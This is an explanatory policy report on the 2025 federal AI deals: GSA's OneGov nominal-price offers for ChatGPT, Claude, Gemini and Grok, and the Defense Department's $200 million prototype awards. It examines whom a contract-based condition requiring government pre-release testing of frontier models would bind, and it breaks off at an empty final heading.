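# The 2025 OneGov and Defense Department AI deals: whom a contract-based testing condition would reach

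## Contract-linked testing and the question of whom it reaches

In 2025 the US government made two sets of deals with the companies that build the most capable AI models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, signed agreements that gave agencies OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini at nominal prices. The Defense Department separately gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each.

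Some people who want the government to check powerful models for dangerous abilities see contracts like these as a way to do it. As a customer, the government can set terms that a regulator could not impose without a law. The usual proposal is a testing condition, meaning a contract term or eligibility rule that requires a developer to let the government test its models, or to pass a test, in order to sell to it. If the government attached such a condition to deals like those of 2025, whom would it bind?

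### The office that already does the testing

The government already tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) with the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. It is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and make it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

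The office has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the federal government began using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The office's page on NIST's site is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and in late October FedScoop called it "recently renamed" in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The core sentence of its remit is the same as in 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI". Nearly everything written about its agreements uses the older name, CAISI.

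OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the first two to suit the Trump administration's priorities. According to the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before their public release, assess them again afterward, and do other research with the developers. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

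That count is of evaluations, so it doesn't show how many models or companies were tested. Some evaluations don't need a company's permission. The office has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and whose parameters anyone can download and run. An agreement, or a contract term replacing it, matters most for unreleased models and for closed models, which run only on the servers of the developer or its partners.

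Scale AI, one of the office's partners, has published a test that gives some idea of what the results look like. The test, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions accurately, with the best at about 67%, and usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Before a procurement officer could act on those figures, someone would have to decide which scores should keep a model out of a contract. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that such policy decisions are for the government to make.

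The agreements do not address that decision. NIST describes their product as shared information and voluntary improvements by the developers, and gives no pass mark. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. CAISI's standing has also been shaky. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that CAISI was told to take down the May announcement while the White House worked out an executive order on AI.

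Still, the companies with testing agreements are nearly the same as those in the 2025 deals. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies with Defense Department awards, all have testing agreements, and so do the three whose products GSA bought at nominal prices. A condition that required only access would cover what these companies already provide, but stopping could then put their contracts at risk.

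### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section created a second testing channel alongside CAISI's. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things.

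One was to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models cross it. The other was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer may ask whether a model in progress is covered and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer may also help choose these partners, who can get the model before the public does so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

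The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Jessica Tillipman, who writes on government procurement, recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from technology leaders who worried in part that voluntary review would become licensing in all but name. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and kept the disclaimer.

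The disclaimer covers what a company may build and release but does not mention government purchasing, so it leaves open what the government may ask of a company that wants to sell to it. Tillipman argues that agencies can therefore favour or require participation through the solicitations and contract terms they already write, without any licensing power. This is a forecast about how agencies will behave, though Tillipman can point to earlier federal security schemes that began as guidance and became requirements. The order already ties the covered label to distribution, since it directs officials to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

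The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. They did not publish it and had no plans to, so outsiders have only a partial account from people who attended or were briefed.

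On those accounts, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that the framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk, and that it expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible, which rules out early checkpoints, and that a mix of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge. It adds that during the 30 days a submitted model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it.

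The exclusion of open models spares companies that release their weights a layer of process, but some of them fear losing customers to closed products that the government has reviewed. It also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that this "was never going to be the right tool" for models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

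In September sources still could not tell Axios, for another *Scoop* (2026), how the framework defines a covered model or who reviews one. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing partly that secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things nobody outside could establish. At the end of September Trump and six AI companies had signed a further voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

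The order gives agencies a ready-made category to use in contracts. An agency that wanted a testing condition could write "covered frontier model" into the contract. The threshold for that term is classified, and the NSA would decide whether a bidder's model met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets that standard and applies it, with no outside check on errors. The objection has some force while participation is voluntary, and more once a sale depends on the outcome. The condition would also carry over the framework's closed-source limit, if the accounts of the framework are right.

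### The proposal to make contracts depend on testing

On 11 May 2026, three weeks before the order, the Washington AI policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump for something firmer. Its letter to the White House, sent under the name of its president, Brad Carson, welcomed reports of a plan to screen frontier models before release. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Carson argued that models had become so consequential that national security should not depend on what developers choose to do.

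Carson did not list the companies that the regime would cover. It would apply to any developer that spent $100 million or more on computing to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, and to any frontier developer with $500 million or more in annual revenue from AI products and services. Affiliates count together, so that a company cannot escape by splitting itself up. Carson targets developers, arguing that a system's abilities now come from the underlying model together with the software around it and the computing behind it, so any threshold based on the model alone will go out of date. The thresholds are also meant to exempt small companies. Godoy (2026) noted in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that California uses a similar threshold for safety reporting. The letter does not define "frontier model", although both of its thresholds depend on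 the term.

To enforce testing, Carson suggested that the government condition federal contracts on a developer's "having completed" the pre-deployment evaluation and "receiving a greenlight for release". The first condition resembles what five companies already do with CAISI. The second is new because a developer could cooperate fully and still lose its eligibility for contracts. Carson wanted CAISI to have at least a technical-advisory role but did not settle who would give the greenlight.

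Besides the contract condition, Carson proposed mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and asked for a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department with power to impose civil penalties. These additions make sense because, under the definition, a developer can cross either dollar threshold without selling anything to the government, and a contract condition alone would not bind it.

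According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House's cyber office was working that same month on a framework under which the Pentagon would safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. Testing would depend on government use of the model, regardless of the developer's size. A small developer with one government customer would therefore fall under this framework but not Carson's scheme, and a large developer with no government customers would fall only under Carson's.

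The James Madison Institute, a think tank, opposes coercive conditions of this sort and considers CAISI's voluntary testing enough. It worries that a later administration could turn a requirement to show guardrails against cyberweapons into one to explain why a model disagrees with federal policy. The worry has some basis, since Tillipman reports that the Department of Energy already makes compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" material to award and payment. But it applies much more to a greenlight than to access, because a company that only has to open its models to testers has no changing standard to satisfy. Carson saw a version of the danger. The letter proposes a public catalogue of test methods and findings, along with recusal rules for reviewers from any government body in litigation or a contract dispute with the company under review. The government was fighting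 Anthropic in court at the time.

### Four questions that fix the reach

How far a testing condition would reach depends on which contract includes it, which company signs that contract, which models and uses the condition covers, and how long it lasts.

Carson wrote of "federal contracts" in general, but the government buys AI under more than one kind of contract. GSA's agreements serve agencies across the government, while the Defense Department can buy through agreements largely free of the standard procurement rules. A clause that GSA writes for its suppliers is included in a Defense Department award only if the Defense Department adds it, and vice versa.

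The company that signs a government contract may not have built the model it supplies. Agencies buy from resellers, cloud platforms and integrators, any of whose products may contain a frontier model. Some clauses expressly bind subcontractors, and the Department of Energy's does so at every tier. Where a clause does not, Tillipman argues, the main contractor still has a strong reason to pass the requirement on, because a supplier's failure can make the contractor's own certifications to the government false and expose it to liability under the False Claims Act. The condition can therefore affect a developer that has no contract with the government. Whether that developer must open an unreleased model to federal testers is less clear, since its customer may have no right to demand that.

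A narrowly drafted condition would lose the most coverage over models and uses. If it covered only the model the agency is buying, the government would test a product that is often already on public sale, and would have no right to learn about the developer's next model or one the company uses only internally. A condition tied to the developer, as in Carson's definition, could cover all of these, including models that no agency wants. However, Carson's wording does not specify whether a company must complete an evaluation of only the model on offer or of every frontier model it makes.

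A contract-based testing condition may also be short-lived. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. Carson warned that a later administration could reverse a new order as easily, and urged the White House to work with Congress on a statute. Tillipman is more optimistic, arguing that federal security frameworks tend to outlive the administrations that create them, and cites FedRAMP, the scheme for approving cloud services, which began as guidance and became law. But FedRAMP's requirement kept applying for years as agencies continued to buy, whereas a developer with a one-year agreement can end its testing obligation by declining to renew.

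## The GSA OneGov agreements and their prices

OneGov is GSA's programme for negotiating with technology suppliers once, on behalf of the whole federal government. Agencies had been buying the same software under separate contracts, often at different prices. In March 2025 President Trump ordered them to consolidate their purchasing, and GSA launched OneGov the next month. By the end of the year it had made 19 agreements, according to GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025). Most cover ordinary business software from companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and ServiceNow. GSA put the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals through the same process, so a testing condition for those products would have to fit into it.

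### How an agency gets a model

The process starts with the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing catalogue of contracts with pre-negotiated terms and prices. Agencies can order from it without negotiating from scratch. On 5 August 2025 GSA announced that it had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Schedule. A developer without its own Schedule contract can sell through a reseller that has one. Carahsoft, which distributes technology to government buyers, sold all three products this way.

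The supplier then proposes a temporary discount, which GSA calls a limited-time offer. In its December 2025 guidance, GSA asks that the product already be in broad use and that the discount be open to all customers and match or beat any existing discount. The offer should last until at least 30 September 2027, and ideally for the rest of Trump's term. GSA also looks at the supplier's existing contracts and its compliance with federal cybersecurity standards. None of the published criteria concerns what a model can do or whether anyone has tested it. GSA issued this guidance after making the AI deals, and none of the AI companies' nominal-price offers from 2025 ran as long as GSA later asked.

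After GSA accepts an offer, an agency that wants the product still has to order it. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, the programme's online catalogue, OneGov does not exempt agencies from the ordering procedures in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The agency has to get quotes, document its decision and go through its own approvals. Its security staff also have to authorise the product. An agency can let a contractor order at the OneGov price if the contractor needs the product for government work.

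A OneGov agreement sets a price that agencies may use but does not commit them to buy anything, and GSA can announce one before any agency places an order. For example, Google had offered Workspace, its office software, through OneGov at a steep discount, but the Transportation Department made a commitment only when it chose Workspace under a five-year contract worth $89 million. Executives at Google and Carahsoft told FedScoop that the OneGov savings had made that contract possible.

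The two steps can also involve different companies. GSA announced each AI deal as an agreement with the developer, but the agency's order usually went to a reseller. According to Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a one-page guide for buyers, agencies could get the $1 Claude deal only through Carahsoft's own Schedule contract. GSA describes the use of resellers as a transition and wants direct contracts with developers in the long run. As of 25 November 2026, however, *Buy SI*, GSA's current price list, still listed a reseller as the contact for buyers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. If GSA wrote a testing condition into the Schedule contract, it would bind Carahsoft, which has no model to test.

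Agencies can sometimes get a OneGov price without using the Schedule. Google was willing to match its discount on other government contracts, according to Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, has said that some agencies may have used OneGov prices to bargain on contracts that GSA had no part in. An agency that buys this way may not get the clauses that GSA attaches to the Schedule, which could include a testing condition.

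### The 2025 offers

OpenAI was first. On 6 August 2025, GSA announced that each participating federal agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations, for $1 for a year. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described the offer as covering the executive branch. The reseller's terms, in Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, were broader and defined an eligible buyer as any department, agency or other body of the federal government.

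In the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson said the Schedule price for ChatGPT Enterprise had been $191 per user per year. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 and one with 5,000 users $955,000, but under the new deal each owed $1.

OpenAI's $1 offer gave agencies unlimited use of its advanced models for 60 days, which Carahsoft's terms set at 100 million usage credits. After that, agencies could buy more credits in packs. OpenAI and its partners sold training and support separately, at prices that rose with the number of users. The offer had a fixed end date, so an agency that signed up late got less than a year.

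Anthropic followed on 12 August. GSA offered Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government to civilian executive agencies, Congress and the federal courts for $1 for up to a year. Executive agencies could order through the Schedule. Congress and the courts had to approve the arrangement and buy through their own contracts on the same terms, so even a condition covering the whole Schedule would not have reached their orders. The offer did not cover the Defense Department.

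GSA promised agencies access to Anthropic's frontier models. Carahsoft's guide repeats that promise but limits the offer to the base versions of Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller models. The $1 price therefore did not cover Opus, the company's largest and strongest model at the time. Testing only what an agency bought under the offer would have missed the model most likely to worry a tester.

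GSA's 2025 announcement offered Anthropic's Claude to each participating agency for $1, under the heading "Access for $1 Per Agency". Carahsoft, which took the orders, also priced the deal per organisation. In 2026, however, some reporters gave the price as $1 per user, among them Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. GSA's own catalogue also labelled the offer "$1 per User" in August 2026.

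GSA's catalogue is a poor guide to whether a price is per user or per agency. In May 2026 GSA was also labelling OpenAI's deal "$1 per User", but by August it had changed the label to "$1 per Agency", the price announced in 2025. So the 2025 Claude price was $1 per agency. GSA dropped Claude from OneGov for part of 2026, during the government's dispute with Anthropic, and could have set a new per-user price when it brought the offer back, but a mistaken label seems more likely. The difference in cost is small, since at $1 per user a 1,000-person agency would have paid $1,000 a year, about half a percent of what ChatGPT had cost before.

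Google undercut both companies on 21 August with Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. GSA (2025) described a wider bundle than the other two, with enterprise search, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool, ready-made agents and tools for employees to build their own. The standard package covered 1,000 users, and agencies could add more at no cost during the promotion. GSA first called the offer valid "through 2026" but later listed it as a 12-month deal. In May its catalogue listed an end date of 31 December 2026, and in August it listed 30 September 2026.

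xAI joined on 25 September 2025 at 42 cents per agency. Its offer runs for 18 months, to March 2027, according to PYMNTS's *xAI Offers Federal Agencies Grok AI Models and Support for 42 Cents*. By the end of the year GSA also had a deal with Perplexity, whose search and drafting service costs $0.25 per agency. Perplexity's product draws on several leading companies' models, so an agency that orders it may be using a model from a developer that has no part in the deal. Larger technology companies mixed AI into wider packages. Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for the first year alongside discounts on its other software, and Amazon offered up to $1 billion in credits across civilian agencies for cloud and AI services.

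### What the savings figures measure

In April 2026, GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* reported that total for 20 agreements. By September, GSA put the savings at about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements, and said those agreements had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. AI products therefore account for more than four-fifths of the savings GSA credits to OneGov, and GSA was getting several of these products for almost nothing.

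Bot Mutiny's blog post *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) points out that the September announcement does not explain how GSA calculated the savings. The $1.4 billion in savings comes to $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees GSA counts. It would pay for about 7.3 million annual ChatGPT subscriptions at the old price of $191, or about two per employee. Agencies were never likely to buy that many. GSA may have multiplied list prices by the number of people with access, for several products at once. This is a guess, but it fits GSA's request, in its guidance to suppliers, for "projected cost savings/avoidance".

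If that is roughly how GSA did it, the $1.4 billion is the list price of what it offered. Agencies' actual savings would then be smaller, because an agency that would never have paid $191,000 for ChatGPT did not save $191,000 by getting it for $1. Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026) quotes Smeltzer as saying that the total may leave out agencies that used OneGov prices to get a better deal elsewhere, which would understate the savings.

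There is much less data on actual use. The 3.5 million figure counts people with access, and GSA has published no count of regular users alongside it. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) also counts access, reporting that more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT under the company's existing agreements. The company gives examples of successful use, such as a trial at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains from ChatGPT in literature reviews. Such a result shows that some employees found the tool useful, but not how many agencies rely on it.

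OpenAI's 2026 agreement may produce better numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of GSA's OneGov page, it requires the company to give GSA data on usage and savings, with a checkpoint after one year. The summary mentions no duty to publish the data. As of the end of October, Bot Mutiny had found no figures on whether any agency had ordered under the new terms.

### The 2026 renewals

The OpenAI and Anthropic offers were originally due to end in August 2026. GSA moved both end dates to 30 September, the last day of the federal fiscal year, and by August it listed the same date for Gemini. The three deals diverged after that.

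OpenAI was the first to agree new terms, in a 27-month agreement that GSA announced on 10 September. It runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 and replaces the $1 fee with a 50% discount on metered use, which is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and set no minimum commitment. All three branches of the federal government can buy, as can state, local and tribal governments, which by OpenAI's count extends eligibility to about 23 million public employees. Buyers can order from OpenAI directly, through resellers or on cloud marketplaces. The agreement includes GSA's own AI terms and conditions.

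The new agreement includes specialised tools as well as the general chatbot. OpenAI approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, its product for network defenders, at half the commercial price. Government defenders can also request Daybreak Red, which helps them find and confirm exploitable flaws, but at full price. Trump's June order set out to benchmark cyber abilities, so this part of the deal is closer to the concerns behind a testing condition than ordinary office use is.

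Anthropic first got a one-month extension, to 31 October. Four days before it ran out, GSA announced a new agreement with a 40% discount on metered use across Claude models and no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). The discount lasts until January 2029 and is open to federal agencies and state, local, territorial and tribal governments. GSA agreed to these terms while Anthropic was still in a legal fight with the Defense Department.

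Google has kept its original price and extended it twice. GSA moved the end date to 15 November and then, two days after that date passed, to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Neither side explained why; Google declined to comment and GSA did not immediately respond. As of early December, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity were still available for less than a dollar. The table gives the 2025 price of each offer and the terms on GSA's price list of 25 November 2026.

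| Supplier | 2025 price | Price in November 2026 | End date | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off metered use | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off metered use | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
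| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

### What changes when agencies pay for use

Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, presented the new pricing as the next stage of a plan. In her account, agencies had wanted to try the tools before committing to a long-term purchase, and now that AI is part of their regular operations, they can pay for what they use.

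For an agency, the immediate change is that its bill depends on how much its employees use the service. The announced terms include neither a price per token nor the list price to which the discount applies, so any cost estimate is only an illustration. If each of 1,000 employees used $20 a month at OpenAI's list price, the agency would owe $240,000 a year before the discount and $120,000 after it. That is less than the $191,000 it would have paid under the old subscription, but far more than the $1 it paid in 2025. The discounted bill would reach $191,000 at about $32 of list-price use per employee per month, and more use would raise it further.

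Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester has warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Gartner, another research firm, adds that customers have trouble predicting their bills because suppliers are not open about how they count tokens. Agencies could ignore these problems under the $1 deals, but now they need spending limits and a budget line, and many may have neither. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) reports that the Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group, worries that agencies will keep deployments small or drop useful tools because nobody budgeted for the price after the discount. The group has urged agencies to include the expected costs in their 2027 operating plans.

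Some agencies will find it hard to stop paying. Tillipman, quoted by FedScoop, argued that an agency leaving one of these products must also undo months of dependence on it. Gemini customers have not yet had to choose between paying and leaving. Under Carahsoft's terms for the current promotion, they must renew at a per-user price when it ends. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted a different pricing model.

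The change also affects what a supplier would lose by walking away. When an agency paid $1, the supplier gave up almost no federal revenue, though it did give up the chance to turn users into paying customers. With metered pricing, it would lose real revenue, but GSA has not disclosed how much. Agencies have not committed to a minimum purchase, so an agency can cut its spending to nothing by no longer using the product, without cancelling a contract.

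GSA could most easily ask a supplier for more when its offer expires, because the supplier then has to negotiate again and GSA need not reopen an agreement that still has years to run. Under the new end dates, Google's offer expires in February 2027, xAI's and Perplexity's in March, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's in the last weeks of Trump's term. If GSA waited for renewals, it could ask Google and xAI to accept a testing condition within months, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not face one until about the time a new president took office.

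## The Defense Department awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

In 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements directly with four frontier AI developers instead of ordering from GSA's catalogue. The agreements were made by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which it created in 2022 to bring its AI efforts together. OpenAI received its award on 16 June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs on 14 July. Each award has a $200 million ceiling. According to the CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning tasks that an AI system carries out in several steps. For example, a chatbot can suggest hotels for a holiday, while an agent can also book them with your credit card (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*).

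The four ceilings add up to $800 million, far more than GSA's one-dollar deals. But the department committed only about $2 million to each company at signing, and it used a type of agreement that is exempt from most of the standard rules for federal contracts.

### A prototype agreement instead of a procurement contract

The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, publishes a daily list of its larger awards. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses the same wording for the other three. Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, called Google's award a contract in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, and OpenAI and the CDAO also used that word. They were speaking loosely, since all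 four awards are other transaction agreements.

An "other transaction" agreement is so named because it is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Congress lets the Defense Department use such agreements for prototypes, which for software usually means a trial version that works well enough for officials to decide whether they want it at scale. "Fixed amount" means that the department pays an agreed sum rather than reimbursing the company's costs.

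The Federal Acquisition Regulation and the department's own supplement to it dictate many of the clauses in a standard contract, but neither applies to these agreements. In an other transaction agreement, the department and the company negotiate nearly everything. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal spending record for OpenAI's award, lists the award as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards. OpenAI also did not have to file a subcontracting plan, in which large contractors normally explain how they will share work with small businesses.

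A testing clause added to the standard rulebooks would therefore not reach these four awards. The department could still add one directly to each award if the company agreed.

Congress limited who can have such an agreement. The usual way to qualify is for a "nontraditional" defense contractor to do a significant part of the work. Otherwise, private parties generally have to cover at least a third of the cost. HigherGov lists all four awards as having nontraditional participation and no private funding. Google counts as nontraditional even though it had already worked for the Navy and the Air Force, because the legal test is whether a company has recently held defense contracts under the full cost accounting standards.

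If the department chose a company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it may award a follow-on production contract, which can be much larger, without holding another competition. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed, so the main remaining condition would be a successful prototype. The department announced a follow-on contract of this kind on the same day as OpenAI's award. The Navy's Military Sealift Command awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. It held no competition, citing the exception for production that follows a prototype agreement. This was an ordinary procurement contract, so the standard rules applied again once the work moved past the prototype.

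Anthropic signed in its own name, while Google and OpenAI signed through their public-sector companies. The July notice lists AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, on the same terms as Anthropic and Google, and does not mention xAI. The CDAO announced three awards that day, to Anthropic, Google and xAI, so xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

| Developer | Company that signed | Date of notice | Ceiling | Committed at signing | End date on record |
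|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 June 2027 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC (by inference) | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |

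The department's notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four awards, but Anthropic described its agreement from the start as lasting two years. HigherGov also lists two-year terms for the agreements with Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*). OpenAI's agreement originally ran for one year, and the department later extended it by another.

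### How much money the department committed

A ceiling is the most the department may spend under an award, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. The four obligations at signing totaled just under $8 million, or 1% of the $800 million combined ceiling in the headlines. The department can spend the rest only by using options, which give it the right but not the duty to buy more work later. Breaking Defense noted in July 2025 that nothing guaranteed the department would use them all.

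OpenAI's award had looked more solid than that. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) described its one-year schedule as in "stark contrast" to the department's other big technology contracts, which advertise huge totals over many years but guarantee only a small share. The spending record suggests that the award was less exceptional than it seemed. When the department last modified the record, on 31 March 2026, more than nine months after signing, it had still obligated about $2 million. By then it had extended the end date by a year and raised the award's value by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

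That record puts the award's potential value at about $2 million as well and shows it as fully funded, so the department would presumably have to amend the agreement again before spending much more. The records for the other three awards have the same figures but date from August 2025, a month after signing, so they would not show any later commitments.

The department also buys from the same companies outside these awards. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training", listed on HigherGov as HB00012690001. It committed $3.5 million, more than OpenAI's award with the $200 million ceiling had brought in commitments.

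Federal AI contracts normally have a large gap between the ceiling and the money committed, though usually not this large. Brookings, a think tank, counted $7.2 billion obligated out of $91.8 billion in potential awards, or about 8%, across federal AI contracts for 2026.

### What the companies supplied

The notices describe each company's work in nearly the same sentence. Each is to develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and in enterprise work, the department's term for its office functions. The companies' own announcements are more specific and differ considerably from one another.

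OpenAI (2025) called its award a pilot and gave mostly administrative examples, such as improving health care for service members and their families and making programme and purchasing data easier to look through, though it also mentioned cyber defence. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies, and one of its officials told Breaking Defense that those policies prohibited developing or using weapons. The department's notice refers to warfighting and contains no such limit.

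Anthropic planned to build prototypes and fine-tune them, or train them further, on the department's own data. It would also exchange performance data with the department and help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned Claude Gov, its models for national security customers. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*, Anthropic had introduced those models a month earlier for work ranging from operational planning to intelligence analysis.

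Google mainly offered infrastructure. Kelly listed the company's AI chips, its Agentspace platform for building agents, and its data centres in the contiguous United States, but did not name any models.

xAI used the occasion to launch Grok for Government, which agencies could also buy through GSA. It planned custom models for national security that would run in classified settings, as Fortune (2025) reported. Little else came out about its award. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for xAI's scope of work, for the department's plans for Grok, and for the names of those who would answer for any failures. Senator Warren's office (2025) said the department had made the award "under questionable circumstances" and objected that Grok had produced misinformation and antisemitic responses.

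Most employees who used these models probably did so by other routes. In the July announcement, the CDAO said it was already giving staff at headquarters and the combatant commands general-purpose models through the Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace. It had also built models into its data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to find and select targets. Palantir, a data analytics company, owns Maven and licenses it to the military (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, so Anthropic's most sensitive military work involved a platform that another company sold.

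The department's shared platform, GenAI.mil, launched in December 2025 to give the department's three million personnel access to commercial models, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. More than 1.3 million people had used it within five months. The department committed about $2 million to each company under the 2025 awards, too little to pay for much use on that scale. A testing condition that applied only to those awards would probably miss most of the models' daily use in the department.

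### Testing in the published terms

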